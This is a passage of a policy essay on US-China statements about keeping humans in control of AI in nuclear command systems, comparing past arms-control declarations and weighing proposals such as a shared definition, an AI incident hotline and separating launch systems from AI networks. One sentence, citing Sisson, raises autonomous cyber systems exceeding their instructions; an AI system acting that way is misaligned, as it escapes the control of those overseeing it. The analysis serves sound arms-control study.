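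No text published by early December is known to include Bessent's version. A Chinese official who denied it would be contradicting an American cabinet member, but not a document, and if Trump's successor ignored it, there would be no agreed wording to cite in response. Biden and Xi's 2024 sentence therefore remains the most precise thing the two countries have said together about AI and nuclear weapons.

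## Whether a cheap statement leads to costlier commitments

In Lima, Sullivan defended the sentence on nuclear weapons as a basic principle from which the two governments could move on to harder work. Critics of such declarations think instead that an easy statement gives leaders something to announce and removes the pressure to agree on anything difficult. A difficult treaty that follows an easy statement does not settle the disagreement, because the same improvement in relations can produce both.

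A declaration helps if it gives officials a task, an argument or a contact that they use to take the next step. It does harm if it leads a government to drop a harder step it had ready, and it may do neither. Three earlier declarations show a mix of these outcomes.

### Reagan and Gorbachev in Geneva

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985. Their joint statement included the line that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which Reagan had already used in speeches. On 8 December 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by mid-1991, with inspectors from the other side watching.

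That treaty came about mostly for reasons other than the declaration. Reagan had proposed eliminating these missiles in 1981. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, when new American missiles arrived in Western Europe, and came back in March 1985, eight months before the summit. The new missiles and a struggling economy gave Gorbachev reasons to bargain. The main obstacle in 1986 was his insistence on tying any deal to limits on Reagan's planned missile defences in space, a dispute the declaration had not helped settle. Gorbachev dropped that condition in February 1987, and the two leaders signed the treaty ten months later.

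Other parts of the Geneva statement probably mattered more. Reagan and Gorbachev also called for early progress in the arms talks, named an interim deal on intermediate-range missiles as one aim, and agreed to have experts study centres for reducing nuclear risk. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to open such centres in Washington and Moscow, where officials would exchange notices of missile launches. American senators had promoted the idea for years before the summit, but in Geneva the two leaders directed officials on both sides to work on it.

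### The same sentence in January 2022

On 3 January 2022 the P5 leaders repeated the Geneva line. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later. On the first day of the invasion, Vladimir Putin warned that any country that interfered would face consequences it had never seen, and three days later he put his nuclear forces on special alert. In February 2023 he suspended Russia's part in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Nuclear-armed states are investing in deterrence instead of cooperation, according to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

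Putin did not clearly break the declaration, and it did not cause the invasion. A leader can believe that nobody would win a nuclear war and still threaten one, because the threat works best when everyone expects a disaster. But the declaration was compatible with the most dangerous nuclear threats in decades, which is a serious weakness in a statement about nuclear danger.

The case gives the critics some support. The five governments published their statement the day before a Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference had been due to open, although the pandemic had already postponed it. Countries without nuclear weapons had complained for years that disarmament was too slow, and the statement gave the nuclear powers something to show them without making any cuts. But the five had no joint cuts ready, so it is hard to argue that the statement replaced any.

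After Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022, the White House reported that they had repeated the sentence and opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Xi could agree to this more easily because he and Putin had both endorsed the principle that January. Nobody has shown that the sentence restrained Russia. Putin endorsed it again with Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in 2026, while the war continued.

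### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

The closest precedent for the Lima statement is a promise that Barack Obama and Xi announced in Washington on 25 September 2015. They agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary spying. The United States already said it did not steal secrets for its companies, so China was the one taking a new position, as it was in Lima.

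Chinese hacking of Western companies did fall. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that break-ins by groups it traced to China had dropped by about 90% in two years. But its figures showed the decline beginning in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. In May 2014 American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and pursuing corruption, which probably made it harder for military hackers to steal secrets as a private business. FireEye could count only the break-ins it found, so some of the fall may have come from hackers switching to fewer, better-hidden operations. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported attempts to hack at least seven American technology and pharmaceutical firms in the three weeks after the pledge, starting the day after it.

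China also made the pledge under threat of sanctions. In the weeks before the summit, American newspapers reported that Obama's officials were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from stolen secrets. Xi sent a senior security official to Washington to negotiate, and the United States did not impose the sanctions. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of a promise replacing a harder step. Obama might answer that the pledge achieved what the sanctions were meant to achieve, at least for a while.

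By November 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, was saying that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. The following month prosecutors charged two men who they said had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. They said part of the campaign, which targeted firms that manage other companies' networks, had begun in 2014. Beijing denied the charges. If the prosecutors were right, some of the theft that appeared to be a relapse had continued since before the agreement.

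The pledge probably reinforced a decline already under way. It also led to regular ministerial meetings where American officials could raise particular cases, and G20 leaders adopted the same rule two months later. But victims of hacking could find evidence on their own networks and complain, whereas automating part of a nuclear command system would leave no evidence on networks outside the government that did it.

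### What the precedents mean for Lima

Three cases are too few to prove a rule, and people remember these declarations partly because of what came next. Still, in the two cases where a government changed its conduct, it was under pressure apart from the declaration. In 1987 the pressure came from American missiles in Europe and Gorbachev's need to save money, and in 2015 from criminal charges and the threat of sanctions. The declarations helped most where they gave officials regular work. Washington applied no comparable pressure over human control, and the Lima statement gave officials no such work.

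Events before and after Lima give Sullivan's argument some support. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. According to Brookings (2025), its participants identified human control of launch decisions as a point of agreement before the two presidents endorsed it. The dialogue later produced several of the more demanding proposals discussed below. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such a statement in 2024, later called it "a valuable first step" in War on the Rocks but added that much work remained.

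In September 2026, China's account of Xi's visit to Washington included the principle that "AI must be kept under human control", and the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. Erica Lonergan, writing in War on the Rocks, saw an echo of the Lima statement in the Chinese wording. The channel seems to have come more from newer worries, since neither American explanation for it depends on the sentence about nuclear weapons. Officials proposed it as a way to report AI incidents that affect national security, and Bessent justified it by the need for openness between the two leading AI powers.

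The Lima statement might also have made the next step easier by putting AI and nuclear weapons on the agenda together. Perry World House suspects that governments could agree more easily on issues where the two subjects overlap than on either subject separately, and has started a project to find measures that Beijing and different American administrations could accept. This is a hope about future talks, but it is worth testing because the prospects for ordinary arms control are poor.

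### Counting missiles and inspecting software

Arms inspectors have long experience counting missiles. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and could check vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Under New START, inspectors visited bases and counted warheads that the hosts had covered to hide their design. In both cases, inspectors learned what they needed from the number and size of objects.

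Inspectors can learn almost nothing about whether software controls a launch from the number and size of computers. The same machine can run a program that displays a warning or one that acts on it, and an operator could remove the human approval step in seconds. If a government let inspectors read the code of its launch software, they might learn how to break into the system. The code might also tell them little about how the system will behave, because a machine-learning system stores what it has learned in a very large set of numbers, and even its own engineers can't reliably predict its behavior from them.

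Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, described a "double-distinguishability" problem for inspectors in a reply to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Inspectors would struggle to tell military software from civilian software, and they could not easily tell a military drone or satellite that uses AI from one that doesn't. Governments would refuse an inspection thorough enough to tell them apart, because it could expose real weaknesses or look like spying.

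A violation could also be much smaller and still matter. Suppose a country has 50 missile bases and its rival may make 18 visits a year, the number New START allowed. If extra missiles would change the balance only when hidden at ten of the bases, inspectors who visited 18 different bases at random would reach at least one of the ten about 99% of the time. An automatic launch program could be dangerous on a single computer. Inspectors would reach the base with that computer 36% of the time, and if they recognised the program on only one visit in ten, they would catch it less than 4% of the time. The number of bases and the recognition rate are invented, but a government could hide one program far more easily than a militarily useful number of missiles.

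A government could use cryptography to help a rival check that its launch software had not changed. It would run the software through a mathematical function that produces a short string of characters, and give its rival the string. Nobody could reconstruct the software from the string, but changing even one line of the software would produce a different string. Inspectors could later run the function on the live computer and compare the strings. They would still need access to the computer, and they would not learn what the software did or whether another computer could send the same order.

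Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity scholar at Stanford, made the difficulty of verifying international agreements one of five principles for using AI in nuclear forces (Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*). China-US Focus similarly objected that parallel unilateral statements leave each government unable to verify or enforce the other's promises. The Shenzhen understanding has the same problem. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither government had explained how it would work in practice.

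All this makes a direct ban on AI inside a command system unpromising. Governments can check conduct more easily than code, for instance whether officers answer a call, publish a doctrine or let foreigners watch an exercise. The proposals for building on Lima differ a good deal in how much of what they require is visible from outside:

| Proposal | What a state would give up | What its rival could check from outside | Likely source of resistance |
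|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definition of meaningful human control | room to call light supervision "control" | the published text, but not compliance with it | the Pentagon and Russia |
| No autonomous attacks on NC3 | automated cyber operations against missiles | some intrusions, but rarely whether a human ordered them | military cyber planners |
| Hotline for AI incidents | secrecy about accidents | whether anyone answers | officials who fear admitting fault |
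| Comparison of AI functions | very little, because the sources are public | purchases, technical journals, industry reports | officials who want to keep uses of AI vague |
| Exchange of doctrine and test methods | some secrecy about nuclear procedures | consistency with exercises and purchases | the Chinese military |
| Separation of launch systems from AI networks | faster warning and planning | almost nothing | both militaries |
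| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms | some future drones, bombers and submarines | some bases and vehicles, but not always the payload | Russia |

### A shared definition

In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI*, a pair of proposals by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. The Straits Times carried a Reuters summary, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals.

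Jiang wants the two governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different levels of machine autonomy. The concern is sensible because Biden and Xi left "human control" undefined. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) likewise found that unclear terms were holding back norms and standards. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, in another reply to Sisson, warned that in many supposedly supervised systems the human gives only formal approval and has little real chance to intervene.

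Agreeing on a definition would be hard. When the Brookings and Tsinghua teams met in Munich to work on a glossary, they discussed six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that each side explained what it meant by the terms instead of looking for a shared meaning. These experts had no power to bind anyone, and diplomats whose words would restrict their own armed forces would have more reason to disagree.

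Four months earlier, Jiang had explained the principle as preventing "other people or machines" from making unauthorised decisions, which would give national leaders absolute control (Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*). His version is mainly about who has authority, while the American formula is about how people take part in each critical step. A system that wrote all the advice for a leader but left the final choice to him could therefore satisfy Jiang's version and violate the American one.

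A definition would leave each government less free to interpret its promise generously. The other government could not verify compliance from the text, but it could tell whether a known practice was allowed. Saalman (2026) explained in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* that American policy uses "human control" for nuclear decisions but the looser "human judgement" for conventional force. Some aircraft carry both kinds of weapon, so the Pentagon could also fear that a strict nuclear definition would spread to conventional ones. Russia has already opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements.

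A more achievable first version might list examples and leave "human control" undefined. The two governments could agree that an automatic launch after a loss of contact is not under human control. Agreeing about software that discards a radar signal would probably be much harder.

### Attacks on command systems

Sisson proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. She argues that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the country it attacked could not easily tell whether the attack was intentional. Jiang likewise proposed banning autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems and protecting energy, finance and health care.

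Other versions go further. Kahl suggested adding to the Lima commitment a pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's NC3, even if a human gives the order. In his May paper, Jiang suggested that neither side should attack the AI systems inside the other's NC3, including by corrupting their training data. His proposal would forbid some attacks that use no AI.

Sisson's version would restrict the two countries least but is the hardest to check. A victim might find the malicious software, but would rarely find out whether a person in the other country had approved the attack or a program had started it. A ban on all attacks against NC3 would be easier to judge, because any proven attack would violate it, but it would require much larger concessions. Jiang described the American "left-of-launch" strategy, which aims to stop enemy missiles before they take off, partly by cutting the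 links through which commanders send orders. A US president who accepted a complete ban would have to give up that option against China.

Intelligence agencies would object too, because they want to know whether a rival is preparing to launch, and the access they use to watch a network may also let them disable it. If a ban allowed spying but not sabotage, a government that discovered an intruder would still have to guess the intruder's purpose. A state also can't easily avoid a command system whose boundaries it doesn't know. Jiang noted that NC3 can be spread across many sites and use civilian networks, so he wants the two sides to discuss how to recognise those parts. The Chinese military might hesitate to name them for fear of handing over a list of targets.

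Sisson's version could still be useful. A country that orders its forces to obtain human approval reduces the risk of an accidental attack on a rival's command system, even if the rival can't verify the order. But the order gives the rival little evidence of what those forces will do.

### A hotline for AI incidents

Jiang also wants a dedicated military hotline. He worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to something suspicious, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. A caller could explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

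The United States and China took a step in this direction within weeks, with the incident channel that the White House announced after the September summit. But that channel covers AI incidents generally, while Jiang wants a line between the two militaries. Lonergan noted that the channel also has no means of verification or enforcement. Still, it is the clearest case so far of the two governments moving beyond statements about human control.

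A hotline requires very few concessions on weapons or software. The caller gives up some secrecy, because reporting an accident means admitting that something failed and may help the rival find a weakness. The other side can check that the line works by calling, without seeing any classified system. This makes a hotline easier to test than anything else on the list, although a government could still answer promptly and lie.

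The main objection concerns how China handles crisis calls. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University questioned the value of the existing military crisis line because Chinese officials refused American calls during the balloon incident of February 2023. She argued that junior officers can't act on their own and that the leadership may take days to decide how to respond. China-US Focus also described an AI incident line as being of "questionable value" given earlier failures. A cyber exchange between automated systems could end long before Beijing chose someone to speak for it.

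Routine notices might reduce this problem. The Moscow–Washington hotline carries frequent test messages, and officers at the risk reduction centres that opened after the 1987 agreement exchanged ordinary notices. If American and Chinese officers had to send a test message every day and a short standard report after any serious AI accident, answering would require no political decision. Beijing could still shut the line in anger, but Washington would notice the missed test message the same day.

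In a May paper, Jiang proposes adding an accident procedure modelled on civil aviation, in which investigators try to establish what failed and why. But aviation investigators can examine wreckage and recordings, and militaries would be reluctant to share the equivalent for a secret weapon. The two governments could begin with a drone collision in open water, where each side has its own evidence, and exclude nuclear systems.

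### Saalman's comparison of functions

Lora Saalman of SIPRI suggested starting with what AI does in each country's forces instead of what governments promise. She compared China, India and the United States using official documents, technical journals, and media and industry reports. The United States publishes far more about its command system than China does, so outsiders cannot tell from similar promises whether people are in control at the same stages. But public sources cover functions such as warning, guidance, maintenance and planning more evenly across countries.

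Officials could go through those functions one at a time and say where a person makes the decision. They could easily start with software that predicts when a bomber needs repair, which is much less sensitive than software that analyses a missile warning. Neither government would have to disclose anything new at first, and each could compare the other's answers with equipment purchases and scientific papers.

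This approach is weak because the public record is thinnest near the launch decision, where the information matters most. Some of the evidence is also indirect. Saalman inferred that the American B-2 bomber probably uses AI much as the B-52 does, because their needs are similar, and found no explicit mention of AI on the Trident missile. Companies can exaggerate what their products do, and a government could plant misleading reports. The comparison would be useful for preparing questions for a meeting, but it couldn't confirm that a command system keeps a human in charge.

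Saalman also questioned how willing the United States would be to accept limits, since the Trump administration puts competitiveness in AI ahead of regulation. Her comparison would require no limits at first, which may be its main advantage with that administration. Chinese officials might still resist the comparison because it would make their general phrases about human control more specific.

### Exchanging doctrine and test methods

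An exchange of doctrine would go further, because officials would explain how they keep a human in control. Jiang proposed that the two governments restart their strategic stability talks, identify situations in which leaders could lose control, and compare their definitions and safeguards. Kahl proposed that they exchange the principles and procedures they use to test military AI, but "not code".

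China would give up more secrecy than the United States, which has already published much of its procedure. Beijing has traditionally treated uncertainty about its smaller nuclear force as protection against a first strike. American officials might refuse to give a detailed account in return for slogans. They could ask for equally detailed answers to the same short questions, such as whether a human must examine a warning before it reaches the leader.

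No first use would also come up. Jiang reported that some Chinese experts think the policy simplifies NC3 and reduces time pressure, because a country that waits for a nuclear attack before responding has less need for instant decisions. That is a fair point about AI as well as deterrence, but successive American presidents have declined to adopt such a policy. If a Chinese delegation made it a condition, the talks could end before the two sides had compared any safeguards.

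The other side could check a doctrine against visible behaviour. If China said that commanders must confirm every launch order by hand, satellites and intercepted signals might show whether exercises left time for it. One exercise that did not would prove little, but a long record of them would be hard to explain. Test methods are harder to check, since good rules on paper do not show that anyone follows them. The recipient could still use them to improve its own systems.

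### Keeping AI away from the launch system

Separating the systems that launch nuclear weapons from networks that use AI seems to be the most direct safeguard. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, told the South China Morning Post that countries broadly agree on keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. This is too optimistic if he means the nuclear powers, since several of them want to use AI for warning or communications.

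Complete separation would conflict with American plans to connect NC3 to the Pentagon's wider command network, and it would also be unwelcome in China. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, argued that Beijing's progress towards launch on warning gives it more reason to use AI on sensor data. Chinese experts disagree about the risk. Saalman cited a 2018 Tsinghua report that predicted better reconnaissance would reassure nuclear rivals, and a 2022 paper from Dalian Maritime University that predicted AI would make early warning more reliable. In the United States, the conservative Heritage Foundation argued for limited use in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*.

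Sun objected to the related idea of separating nuclear from conventional systems. Missiles, bombers and satellite links often serve both purposes, so he thought a technical separation could be impossible or even make matters worse. If a military uses AI to run a satellite network that also carries nuclear orders, it would have to build a second network or remove AI from the first. Either change would be expensive, and a rival could not confirm it without a detailed map of the system.

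A smaller separation would cover only the last link, between the authorised order and the weapon. A military could require a person to turn a physical switch that no network can operate. The military would lose the option of an automatic launch but could still use AI in warning and planning. Foreign officers could inspect a sample switch, though they couldn't be sure that every missile had one or that engineers had not built a way round it. In a compatible proposal, Jiang called for each country to review its own nuclear fail-safes, kill switches and parallel systems that prevent one fault from disabling everything, and to share only what it could discuss openly.

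Jiang also proposed a ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed platforms, starting with a promise not to deploy them in places such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. Because the ban would limit hardware, satellites could help verify it by watching bases and vehicles, though they could not always tell whether a drone carried a nuclear weapon. Washington might give up the future option of flying nuclear-armed B-21s without a crew, since the Air Force designed the new bomber to allow for uncrewed flight. American officials might also see a rule for the Taiwan Strait as a first step towards limiting their forces there. Russia is developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo, and would be the obvious opponent of the worldwide treaty that Jiang hopes will eventually follow.

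Geiss suggested a moratorium on crossing technical thresholds that scientists would define, and thought the United States and China should discuss it. A moratorium might slow the most dangerous developments before either military depended on them. But the two governments would first have to agree on the thresholds and then trust each other not to cross them in secret, which again raises the problem of inspecting software.

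### More signatures or deeper commitments

The least demanding next step is to ask more governments to make the same statement as Biden and Xi. Sun has suggested extending the Lima consensus to other nuclear powers, including Britain, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Jiang proposes that China speak to Pakistan and the United States to India, and possibly to North Korea and Israel. He thinks these countries may face greater risks of losing control, and that direct diplomacy may avoid some of the political obstacles to a UN resolution.

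More signatures could discourage a government from openly adopting automatic launch. Training and technical help, which Jiang also proposed, could help countries with weaker safeguards in practice. But another general statement would not show what happens inside any country's command system, and Britain has already promised more than the Lima statement requires. One of Sun's colleagues at Tsinghua called a broad framework between Washington and Beijing "unrealistic" and preferred narrow work where the two countries' interests overlap, such as exercises based on AI accidents. Officials who did these exercises together would at least learn whom to call and how long an answer takes.
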